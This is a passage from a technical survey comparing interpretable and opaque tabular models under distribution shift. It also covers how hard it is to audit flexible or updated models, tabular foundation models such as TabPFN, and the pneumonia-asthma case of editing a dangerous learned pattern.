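Hand tested this on a large British bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both, unchanged, to the alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree's errors were less costly at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to find out who repaid, and by then it had reached roughly the 40,000th customer, so it could only have started using the tree at about the point where the tree's advantage was running out.

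This is one dataset, and the complex model in it is a single decision tree, so we can't tell how a network or boosted trees would have done. The result could equally be read as evidence against hard cut-offs. Stine (*Comment*, 2006) agreed that simple models can achieve a lot but had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. Friedman (*Comment*, 2006) objected that overhyped methods can still be important progress, and gave a zip code classifier as an example. Hand (*Rejoinder*, 2006) accepted the example but suspected that the distributions in that problem hardly change, which would make it a poor test of an argument about drift.

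Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules and an exception to Hand's argument. Analysts can compare classifiers even when they don't know how common each class will be or how serious each kind of error will be. If one classifier is better across the whole plausible range of both, uncertainty about them is no reason to ignore its lead. This helps with label shift, but not when the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

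### No gain to lose

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She argued that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists.

One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that go back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Larger improvements came from reading the models' results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it, and the most accurate models this produced were sparse. Another example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending with a secret formula. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules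 about age, sex and earlier offences predicts new arrests about equally well.

Rudin's evidence mostly concerns accuracy without distribution shift. If she is right, the opaque model starts with no advantage in accuracy, but a shift can still affect two equally accurate models differently if they depend on different features.

Her claim holds better for some types of readable model and outcome than for others. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable methods on 216 real datasets. They used nine methods on the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tuned every method and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six.

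For numerical outcomes, the methods ranked in a clear order. Explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs with curves built from many small trees, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, followed by GAMs with curves from small neural networks. Single trees did worse, and straight-line models were at or near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order, except that boosting machines did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly.

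An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

Billa and colleagues didn't test opaque models. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues, which compared seven GAMs with five opaque models on 20 datasets and found the GAMs competitive. Dimitriadis and colleagues' own GA2M, without any tuning, ranked 11th of 29 models on regression and 7th of 32 on classification across a benchmark of 300 datasets. So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for additive models, but a single tree or a linear model can be noticeably less accurate when the outcome is a number, even before the distribution shifts.

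### Does accuracy carry over to shifted data?

If models that are more accurate before a shift are also more accurate after it, this ordinary accuracy gap is a good guide to performance under shift. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that they are. Across its 15 yes-or-no tasks and 19 methods, accuracy on ordinary test data correlated with accuracy on shifted data at 0.81.

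The gaps varied widely. The best boosted-tree model lost about one point when it predicted income in a new region, but 34 points when it predicted whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. No method consistently beat boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps, but only because they were less accurate on the ordinary data.

Gardner and colleagues did not test single decision trees, linear models or GAMs. The simplest methods they tested were a plain neural network and boosted trees, so we can't learn directly from their results whether shallow models lose more. Extending the results to shallow models also raises three problems.

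First, the correlation pools all the tasks, and some are harder than others. Suppose one model falls from 70% to 66% under shift on one task and from 90% to 86% on an easier task, while a second model falls from 72% to 64% and from 92% to 84%. On both tasks, the better model before the shift is the worse one after it, yet the correlation across the four pairs of scores is 0.98. Gardner and colleagues report that the trend holds across datasets and types of model, but the pooled correlation can't show that it holds for models they didn't test.

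The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned baseline models had a statistically significant performance gap under shift. It would therefore have excluded a task on which shallow models did much worse under shift but boosted trees did not. Anyone who now adds shallow models to the benchmark will be testing them on shifts chosen because they hurt boosted trees.

Much of the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data seems to come from label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, which can lower the accuracy of almost any model. Suppose a model is right about 60% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 84% in a clinic where 20% of patients are sick, but 75% where half are sick, although its accuracy within each group is the same. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the size of the gap and the change in how common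 the outcome was. Together with accuracy on ordinary data, this change explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on shifted data, so knowing the type of model would add little, at least among the types they tried.

Newer opaque models follow the same pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested several tabular foundation models, including TabPFN and TabICL. These are networks trained on a large number of tables before they are used on a new one. The tests covered three of the TableShift tasks: repayment of home-equity loans, voting, and lead levels in children's blood. All the models got worse under shift, with gaps from 0.003 to 0.060, and the relation between ordinary and shifted performance held for them too. This is a small test, but it gives no sign that pretraining removes the problem.

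Accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it much less reliably under concept shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. It found that changes in $p(y \mid x)$ were the most common kind of shift, and that where these changes were strong, accuracy before the shift no longer predicted accuracy after it. The loan example shows how this can happen. A model that fits the old relation between inputs and outcomes more closely gains nothing if that relation has disappeared, and does worse if it has reversed.

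Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, suggested from an exploratory analysis that whatever label shift left unexplained in their own tasks came mainly from covariate shift. The two groups used different datasets and measures, so both could be right about their own data. A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift is coming can't rely on ordinary accuracy to choose between a shallow and an opaque model.

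In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 22 algorithms, including a linear model (logistic regression), boosted trees and TabPFN, on data from one US state and tested them on another. Three tasks and every pairing of training and test state (counting Washington, DC) gave 7,650 shifts. They then counted how often each method won among the shifts where one method beat all others by more than a percentage point.

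The method that won most often was opaque. A language model converted each row of the table, written out as text, into 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network made the prediction from those. This method won 85% of these cases when predicting income and 78% when predicting whether people had moved house, but only 45% when predicting public health insurance. Zeng and colleagues concluded that it does not consistently beat boosted trees. They also chose each model's settings using 32 labelled examples from the new state, which a developer may not have.

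A count of winners doesn't show how far behind the other models were. Logistic regression could come second in every test, half a point behind the winner, and still have a count of zero. The results for income and moving house do favour opaque models, because the winner there led every alternative by more than a point. But they don't show that the linear model had a larger shift gap.

### Regions without training data

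Tests of extrapolation compare readable and opaque models more directly. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) used nine scientific datasets, with outcomes ranging from the melting points of compounds to the weight of fish. They divided each dataset into three to ten clusters of similar cases and tested the models on clusters left out of the training data. For comparison, they also tested the models on randomly chosen cases.

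Their readable model was a straight line with a single input, but they searched hard for that input. A program raised the original columns to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results together. It tried 500,000 such products for each split and kept the one that correlated best with the outcome in a separate validation set. For the strength of concrete, one of the best was

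$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2} \cdot \text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2} \cdot \text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

The opaque models were a random forest and a neural network that used all the original columns. Muckley and colleagues measured error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

| | Random test cases | New clusters |
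|---|---|---|
| Median error, single-input line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Share of tests the black boxes won | 87% | 60% |

$R^2$, which is one minus the square of this error, fell from about 0.89 to 0.41 for the black boxes and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the line. The black boxes lost more than twice as much but were still slightly more accurate in the new clusters, where neither did very well.

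The design favoured the linear model, partly because Muckley and colleagues ran the black-box models on the default settings of a standard package. They thought that tuning might improve interpolation but worsen extrapolation. That worry is reasonable if the tuning uses random test cases, but they could have tuned on whole held-out clusters instead.

The validation set is a bigger problem. In the extrapolation tests it consisted of separate clusters, so the program chose an input that had already worked outside the training data. The black boxes had no access to those clusters. When Muckley and colleagues added the chosen input to the black boxes, the models extrapolated as well as before or better in most cases. Still, the line was comparable to the best black box with any set of inputs on four of the nine datasets.

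The line did best where a simple formula nearly determines the outcome. It almost always won on fish weight and the heat capacity of organic molecules. In both cases, the best formulas had a squared correlation above 0.85 with the outcome. Such outcomes are probably more common in physics and engineering than in credit or medicine.

Dimitriadis and colleagues more directly compared a GA2M, an additive model they built from smooth curves, with LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. They cut whole regions out of the training data before comparing the two. All the outcomes and inputs were numerical.

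An evolutionary search was used to find hard regions. It picked a compact region in the interior of the data, and a second program fitted a model to everything outside it. The search then moved the region to make that model's predictions inside it as bad as possible. For 28 datasets, the model was a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training cases. For another 12, it was a support vector machine, which usually fits a smooth function. The regions that scored in the bottom third for each dataset were kept.

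The main result comes from 22 of these 40 datasets. The GA2M's $R^2$ fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22, with a mean advantage of 0.247 (one-tailed p = 0.006 from a bootstrap test, or 0.023 from a t-test). It also had the higher $R^2$ inside the missing regions on 16 of them.

The mean overstates the GA2M's usual advantage because two of the 22 datasets supply about 62% of the total. The median advantage is about 0.12. On treasury data, LightGBM fell from 0.99 to −0.28, while the GA2M stayed accurate, falling only to 0.90. On laptop prices, LightGBM fell from 0.65 to −2.36 and the GA2M from 0.67 to −0.01. The laptop result counts as a large advantage for the GA2M, even though its predictions were no better than guessing the average price.

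Dimitriadis and colleagues dropped the other 18 datasets because both models had an $R^2$ below 0 in the missing regions, both scored above 0.9 there, or neither had learned the original data well. The results on these datasets were quite different, with the GA2M losing less than LightGBM on only six. On two closely related datasets, cpu-act and cpu-small, the GA2M's $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's fell to about −5.5 on both.

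Comparing the models on these two datasets isn't very informative, since both were useless there, but the size of their errors still matters. A user doesn't know in advance that a new case is in such a region, and an error that is many times larger can do more harm. With all 40 datasets included, the GA2M lost less on 24, which could easily be chance, and the mean difference is about 8 in LightGBM's favour, almost entirely because of those two datasets. I would trust neither mean. The results suggest that smooth additive models usually lose somewhat less than boosted trees in gaps in the data, but occasionally make much larger errors.

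The way the search chose its regions may also matter. The GA2M lost less on 18 of the 28 datasets where the opponent was the nearest-neighbour model, but on only 6 of the 12 where it was the support vector machine, and both collapses were among those 12. This would make sense if regions where averaging does badly tend to be hard for trees, which also predict averages, and regions where one smooth model does badly tend to be hard for another. There are too few datasets to be sure, but Dimitriadis and colleagues did find that the choice of opponent affected which datasets they could make hard.

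Their GA2M includes a term for every pair of features, so it isn't a shallow model either. A reader would have to look at eight curves and 28 heat maps for the eight inputs of the concrete data, and at 20 curves and 190 heat maps for 20 inputs. Each plot is readable by itself, but an ingredient's effect is spread over its own curve and seven heat maps, which may partly cancel out. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. Its results are evidence about additive structure, and a GAM small enough to read in full might do better or worse.

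### Trees and additive models need separate answers

Trees and additive models performed differently when Billa and colleagues also tested their readable methods under shift, so the GA2M's results should not be taken as support for shallow trees. For numerical outcomes, they sorted the cases by outcome, trained on three quarters of the range and tested on the remaining quarter. Single trees and polynomial models fell in the ranking. Boosting machines, symbolic regression and the GAMs built from networks stayed at the top, and linear models with a penalty on large weights held up comparatively well.

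One likely reason is that an additive model can combine effects it has only seen separately. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and a diet lowers it by 10, and the training data contain patients on one or the other but not both. An additive model predicts a fall of 20 for a patient on both. A tree predicts the average of some group of training patients, so it can't predict a fall of more than 10. The additive model doesn't need smooth curves to do this, since a boosting machine's curves are made of many small steps. Its prediction is wrong if the drug and the diet interfere with each other.

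This test is a limited guide to real shifts. Leaving out cases because of their outcome also changes $p(y \mid x)$ in the training data, so it mixes label shift with concept shift. Billa and colleagues ranked readable models only against each other, so a tree's fall in the ranking doesn't show that it lost more than a boosted-tree model or a network would have. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the results again overlapped too much to rank the methods.

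The claim that shallow models lose more under shift therefore has no single answer:

- In regions without training data, linear and additive models generally lost less than the opaque models that researchers compared them with, though they weren't always more accurate afterwards. Single trees have the same trouble with extrapolation as boosted trees, and none of these tests put the two side by side.
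- Under label shift, the accuracy of almost every model changes, and there is little sign that readability matters.
- Under concept shift, a lead on the old data is a poor guide. The best evidence for opaque models is the success of language-model features in two of the three tasks of Zeng and colleagues, while the bank loans are a single case of a tree losing its lead over a linear model.

Cho and colleagues' *Tree of Concepts* uses decision trees as baselines, but it focuses mainly on what happens when people keep updating the models.

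## Why are models that adapt well hard to audit?

To adapt to an unforeseen change, a model must be able to represent relations that weren't in its original training data. Neural networks can do this because they build their own internal features and can fit almost any pattern, but both abilities make them harder to audit. Updating a model makes auditing harder still, because an audit examines the model only as it was at the time.

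### Features without names

A GAM for diabetes has a curve for blood glucose. Developers may refit the curve every month, but it is still the curve for blood glucose, and an auditor can lay the new one over the old one. A network's internal features have no such labels. Suppose one of them is

$$h = \max(0,\; 0.9 \cdot \text{lactate} + 0.1 \cdot \text{age}),$$

with both inputs on a common scale. An auditor tests this feature and notes that it tracks lactate. The hospital then updates the network on recent patients, and the weights become 0.2 and 0.9. The feature now tracks age, so any conclusion that relied on the auditor's note is out of date. In a deep network, most features depend on hundreds of other features, which may have changed as well.

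Comparing a model's weights before and after an update doesn't reliably show how much its predictions have changed. Two networks can have different weights and still make identical predictions, because $3\max(0, x)$ equals $\max(0, 3x)$ for every $x$. A small change in one weight can also reverse the decision for everyone near a cut-off.

The language-model method of Zeng and colleagues is an extreme case of unnamed features, because its small network predicts from 4,096 numbers instead of the table's own columns. To adapt the method to a new US state, the researchers continued training the small network on 32 labelled people from that state and used another 32 to choose the settings.

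This adaptation made the method more competitive. Its share of clear wins rose by 8 percentage points to 86% for predicting whether people had moved house, by 11 points to 56% for public health insurance, and by only one point to 86% for income. For health insurance, the average gain in F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 1.2 points overall and 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift.

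The language model stays frozen, so the 4,096 numbers keep whatever meaning they had, and the update changes only how the small network uses them. Zeng and colleagues measured how the update affected performance, but not how it affected what the network's features respond to. The network performed about the same whether they updated all its weights or left them unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. An owner who chooses the correction can show an auditor exactly what was added, but not what it means.

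### What a flexible model can hide

An auditor may not care about internal features and may only want to know whether a lender approves two groups at similar rates. Even this is difficult if the model is flexible and the auditor can only send it cases and see the answers. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe such an audit as a game:

1. The owner tells the auditor what class of model it uses, such as linear classifiers.
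2. The auditor sends in cases and sees the decisions. Each query can depend on the earlier answers.
3. After the audit, the owner may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to the queried cases. If an answer changed, the auditor could discover the switch by repeating the query.

The property under audit is demographic parity, the difference between the groups' approval rates:

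$$\mu(h) = \Pr[h(x) = 1 \mid \text{group } 1] - \Pr[h(x) = 1 \mid \text{group } 0].$$

Let $V$ be the set of models in the class that agree with all the answers so far. The μ-diameter is the largest difference in $\mu$ between any two of them:

$$\operatorname{diam}_\mu(V) = \max_{h, h' \in V} |\mu(h) - \mu(h')|.$$

If it is small, the auditor's finding will remain approximately true whichever of these models the owner switches to.

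Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated the μ-diameter for a class that can fit any labelling of the population. If the auditor queries a share $q_1$ of group 1 and $q_0$ of group 0, then

$$\operatorname{diam}_\mu(V) = 2 - (q_1 + q_0).$$

Suppose there are 500 applicants in each group, and the lender approves half of each. The auditor queries 100 people per group and finds 50 approved in both. The lender then switches to a model that approves all 400 unqueried people in group 1 and rejects all 400 in group 0. The approval rate is now 90% in group 1 (450 of 500) and 10% in group 0 (50 of 500), but the model's answers for the queried people haven't changed. The lender could equally have favoured group 0, so $\mu$ can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. The μ-diameter is therefore 1.6, which matches the formula.

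The formula depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, not on which people. If a model class can fit any labelling, the auditor can't use the model's answer for one applicant to predict its answer for another. Choosing queries cleverly therefore can't give a smaller μ-diameter than randomly sampling the same number of people from each group.

Choosing queries well can protect one group, but only at the other's expense. Suppose the auditor guesses that the lender wants to favour group 1, and spends all 200 queries on rejected members of group 1 and approved members of group 0. The lender can then raise group 1's approval rate only to 80% and lower group 0's only to 20%, a gap of 60 points instead of 80. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that no choice of 200 queries can reduce this gap further. But the lender can now reject everyone in group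 1 and approve everyone in group 0, a gap of 100 points in the other direction, so the full range is still 160 points, or 1.6.

The original estimate may still have been right. A random sample estimates the current approval rates well, and the sample size needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the population. A guarantee against later switches requires many more queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate $\mu$ to within 0.25, but the auditor has to query more than half of a group to guarantee that $\mu$ stays within that range.

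The result is very different when the class of models is small. Suppose the lender has committed to a single cut-off on a credit score, no two applicants have the same score, and the auditor queries every fifth person in each group in order of score. The cut-off must lie between the highest queried score that the lender rejected and the lowest that it approved. At most four unqueried people from each group fall in between, so neither approval rate can move by more than 0.8 percentage points. The auditor can do better still by starting in the middle and using each answer to halve the range. Ten queries are then enough to locate the cut-off between two neighbouring applicants, after which the lender can't change any of the 1,000 decisions. Yan and Zhang use a similar search along each feature for linear classifiers with several features and groups that follow a normal distribution.

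The auditor gets this benefit only if they know the model class and the lender stays in it. Godinot and colleagues point out that not knowing the class is equivalent to facing one that can fit anything. A secret points score is therefore as hard to audit in this way as a secret neural network.

### Measuring capacity

Most real models are more flexible than a single cut-off but can't fit everything. Godinot and colleagues give the example of a model that can store a limited number of approvals and rejects everyone else. Suppose it can store 100 approvals among the 1,000 applicants, and the audit finds 50 of them. The lender can only move the other 50, so the μ-diameter is 0.2. If it can store 500 and the audit finds 100, the μ-diameter is 1.6 again, the same as for a model with unlimited memory.

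For ordinary models, they measured capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class can fit random labels. An analyst labels $m$ cases +1 or −1 by coin flips, finds the model in the class that agrees best with the labels, and averages the result over many repetitions:

$$R_m = \frac{1}{m}\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma\!\left[\sup_{h} \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the coin flip for case $i$ and $h(x_i)$ is also +1 or −1. A class that can match every coin flip scores 1. One that gets 75% of them right scores 0.5.

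Godinot and colleagues calculated this for about 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (an early kind of linear classifier), decision trees and boosted trees, using data on students' exam results, reoffending and income. They also estimated each configuration's μ-diameter after random audits of a tenth of the data. The μ-diameter increased with capacity on all three datasets. On the exam and income data, the highest-capacity configurations came close to the theoretical maximum. On the reoffending data, no configuration had a capacity above about 0.2, and the effect was weaker.

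The type of model mattered less than its size. Single trees with enough depth reached the maximum, as boosted trees did, so using a single tree doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to audit. On the exam data, which covers only 395 students, even linear models could fit many labellings and became harder to audit.

On the reoffending and income data, the configurations that predicted new cases best had a μ-diameter near zero, so a lender who only wants accurate predictions would tend to choose a model that is easy to audit. But a lender who wants to evade the audit can choose a more flexible configuration, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. These experiments didn't include distribution shift. A lender who expects the relation between inputs and outcome to change has an honest reason to want the extra flexibility, and an auditor can't easily tell this lender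 from one who wants to evade the audit.

The game also ends after one audit, which makes it unusually hard for the auditor. An auditor who could return with new queries would find that, among the people the first audit left out, the lender in the example approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. Verma and colleagues also cite work showing that, under some conditions, auditors can limit manipulation if they have relevant knowledge that the owner doesn't know about.

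### One audit, one version

Repeated audits take a lot of time. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) note that a comprehensive audit can take several months, while owners often have good reasons to update their models sooner. They also object to Yan and Zhang's rule that a model's answers to the auditor's queries must never change, because the rule prevents any meaningful update once the auditor has asked enough questions to determine how the model behaves.

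Ajarra and Basu instead ask which updates would preserve the audited property. In their version, the owner tells the auditor what class of models it may switch to, and the auditor has a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The current model can be of any kind, and the auditor doesn't need to know which. They define two levels of success:

- A class is weakly auditable if a large enough sample lets the auditor find one model in it whose parity is as close to the current model's as the class allows, to within a chosen tolerance and with high probability.
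- A class is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all the models that preserve the property. The resulting set must be correct, with no model in it that fails to preserve the property, and complete, with no suitable model left out.

They call this set the prospect class. If $f^*$ is the model in the new class $\mathcal F$ whose parity best matches the current model's, the prospect class is

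$$\mathcal P(\mathcal F, \epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal F : |\mu(f) - \mu(f^*)| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Suppose a lender's approval rates differ by 5 points and the tolerance is 1 point. If the new class contains a model with the same gap, the lender could switch to any model in that class with a gap of 4 to 6 points.

Such models are hard to find from a sample when the model class is very flexible. A network that can memorise the sampled cases can have a gap of exactly 5 points on those cases and any gap at all in the rest of the population. The auditor needs a class in which a model with the right gap on the sample tends to have the right gap in the population.

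To measure this, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. It resembles the VC dimension, but it counts labellings as the same if they produce the same gap in approval rate between the groups. A straight line in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, so the VC dimension of this class is 3. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight labellings produce only five different gaps: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. Ajarra and Basu count these as five behaviours, which gives an SP dimension of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3.

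Ajarra and Basu prove that a class is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by $\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ requires about four times as many cases. A class can contain infinitely many models and still be auditable, as the class of lines in the plane is. The classes that fail at both levels are those with an infinite VC dimension, such as networks of unlimited width. Real networks have a fixed number of parameters and, as Ajarra and Basu acknowledge, a finite VC dimension. The result therefore doesn't show that real networks are impossible to audit, but the required sample could be impractically large.

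Strong auditability is harder for infinite model classes because nobody can list all the models that preserve the property. Ajarra and Basu draw models at random and estimate the share that preserve it. That share depends on how they draw the models, and they admit that this choice is largely arbitrary.

An update can also preserve parity while changing every individual decision. If a lender approves half of each group and then reverses every decision, it still approves half of each group. An auditor who certified only the approval rates would have no objection.

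An audited property can also change without any update to the model. Suppose a lender's cut-off score of 600 approves half of each group, and then a factory closes and scores in one group fall. That group's approval rate falls too, though the rule is the same. An auditor can calculate the new rates from the applicants' scores if the lender has published the rule, but has to query the model again if it is hidden behind a query service.

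### Adapting through examples

Some models adapt without any change to their weights. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN takes a table of labelled examples and a set of new cases as input, and predicts the outcomes of the new cases in one pass. Its developers train it in advance on millions of artificial datasets. In each one, they hide some of the outcomes and adjust the weights so that the network predicts them better from the remaining rows. A user can then adapt the trained model just by replacing the examples.

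The training approximates a Bayesian calculation. If $\theta$ is a possible process behind the data and $D$ is the table of examples, the network approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

This averages the predictions of all the processes that could have produced the table, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The artificial datasets determine which processes the average includes. In the original TabPFN, each process stays the same throughout a dataset.

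In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version of TabPFN on processes that change over time. They generated each dataset with a structural causal model, which calculates each variable from its causes plus some noise. A second causal model took the date as input and changed the strength of a few of the links between variables. Each example came with a date, so the network could learn to continue a trend. For example, if the effect of income on repayment were 0.9 in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third, the network might predict as though the effect would be 0.3 in the fourth, without having seen any outcomes from that year.

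Helli and colleagues tested the model on data from later periods than its examples covered. On eight artificial datasets, it achieved an area under the curve of 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative. On ten real datasets, the figures were 0.822 and 0.820, a difference well within the margin of error. Its accuracy on the real data was somewhat better, at 73.6% against 71.2%, and its probabilities were more reliable. The gain on artificial data was probably large partly because those shifts were stronger and easier to extrapolate, as Helli and colleagues suggest.

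In a later, less favourable test, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026, *When to Trust a PFN*) ran the drift-resilient version on 14 datasets and found an average change of −1.4 percentage points on shifted data. Three of the datasets on which it did measurably worse are derived from collections of images, where gradual change over time isn't the main problem. The result is stronger evidence against using the model for every kind of shift than against using it on tables of dated records.

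A hospital that refits a decision tree can print the new tree, but giving TabPFN a new table of examples produces no fitted rule to print. The model's weights stay the same, and the rule comes from combining them with the examples when the model runs. A nearest-neighbour model also adapts when someone changes its stored examples, but an auditor can look up the few examples behind each prediction. In TabPFN, every example can influence every prediction through many layers of unnamed features. Helli and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, calling it a "black box" and adding that it is hard to understand which shifts it has recognised.

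This also means an owner can truthfully say that the model's weights haven't changed since the audit, even though its decisions have. The audited version of such a model has to include the table of examples as well as the weights.

### Tabular foundation models in 2026

These models are now among the best for small tables. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that they led on small tables and on tables where the test cases came from the same pool as the training cases. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, they were also competitive when the test cases came from a later period. But boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables and on cases from new groups, such as a hospital or country absent from the training data. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they had no obvious motive to understate its strengths.

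The ranking may already be out of date. The benchmark used version 2.6 of TabPFN, while *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a report on version 3.5. Developers are also training these models on more kinds of shift. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes artificial datasets in which the new cases differ from the examples, and calls such differences the models' primary failure modes. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) combined data from up to four related environments in half of their artificial datasets. Their model had the best average rank on all 11 of their benchmark suites, though this is better evidence of general accuracy than of performance under shift.

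Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, an alarm for batches of new cases on which a model is likely to fail, which works without knowing the outcomes of those cases. The user keeps a small set of familiar cases with known outcomes, and briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while still getting the familiar cases right. These two aims conflict when the new batch resembles the old data, which keeps the model's error on the familiar cases high. They conflict less when the batch is very different, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

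To decide what counts as unusual, the user first repeats the procedure on $K$ batches of ordinary data. If the user fixes all the settings in advance and the alarm goes off only for results in the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of those, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% with $\alpha$ at 5% and 99 batches. The proof that CALD detects harmful shifts covers only extreme ones, and none of the ten benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues checked met the proof's condition. In their experiments, CALD did at least as well as 15 other detectors on harmful shifts, although they chose its learning rates using known shifted data. A hospital can use the alarm to decide when to stop relying on a model, but not to find out what the model has got wrong.

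### More than black-box access

Most of these difficulties are less severe if the auditor can do more than query the model. Godinot and colleagues argue from their theorem that regulators should have deeper access to models or require certificates.

In the lending example, an auditor with the model's weights could run it on all 1,000 applicants instead of 200, and could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to detect any later replacement. With logs of the lender's decisions, the auditor would notice approval rates of 90% and 10% without sending any queries. With the training data, an auditor can find problems before a shift exposes them. For example, an auditor who saw that one hospital used its portable X-ray machine mainly for very ill patients could change only the machine column in a set of test cases and see how much the predictions changed.

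One advantage of models that adapt through examples is that an auditor can find out how a group of patients influences the predictions by deleting their rows from the table and running the model again, with no retraining. But the auditor needs suitable hardware. In the tests of *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, the model LimiX couldn't process a table of 11,807 rows and 17 features in one go, even on a graphics processor with 47 GB of memory.

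Owners who don't want to hand over their models could provide a certificate instead. Godinot and colleagues cite a method that lets an owner prove it trained its decision trees to meet a fairness requirement, without revealing the trees. The owner does most of the computing, and the auditor only checks the proof. An explanation with each answer can also help. For a linear classifier, one case and its decision, together with the nearest case that would have received the opposite decision, determine the whole boundary, because the line between the two cases meets it at a right angle.

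An auditor with full access to a network still doesn't have names for its features, which separate research on interpretability tries to provide. The auditor also needs the right test cases, and a distribution shift may bring cases that nobody thought to include. Sixty yes-or-no inputs allow about $10^{18}$ different patients. An auditor can find out what a depth-four tree predicts for all of them by reading its 16 leaves, but could never run a network on each one.

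## Can a simple model be built to withstand shift without updates?

An expert can read all 16 leaves of a depth-four tree before a hospital starts using it, and a developer can then remove any pattern that looks likely to break. Developers can also prepare for shift by restricting a model to features that should stay reliable, training it against simulated changes, or keeping equally good models in reserve.

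### Editing out a dangerous pattern

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

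The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But such a model can cause harm when a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The model learns the 5% rate, so the hospital sends these patients home, and 20% of them die. Using the model has caused concept shift.

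The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining without the asthma column, but they worried because they had no way to find other patterns like it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, where they could easily change the weight on asthma by hand.

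Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one graph per feature and ten heat maps for pairs of features. Its area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can set that graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so setting one to zero doesn't change their average risk score.

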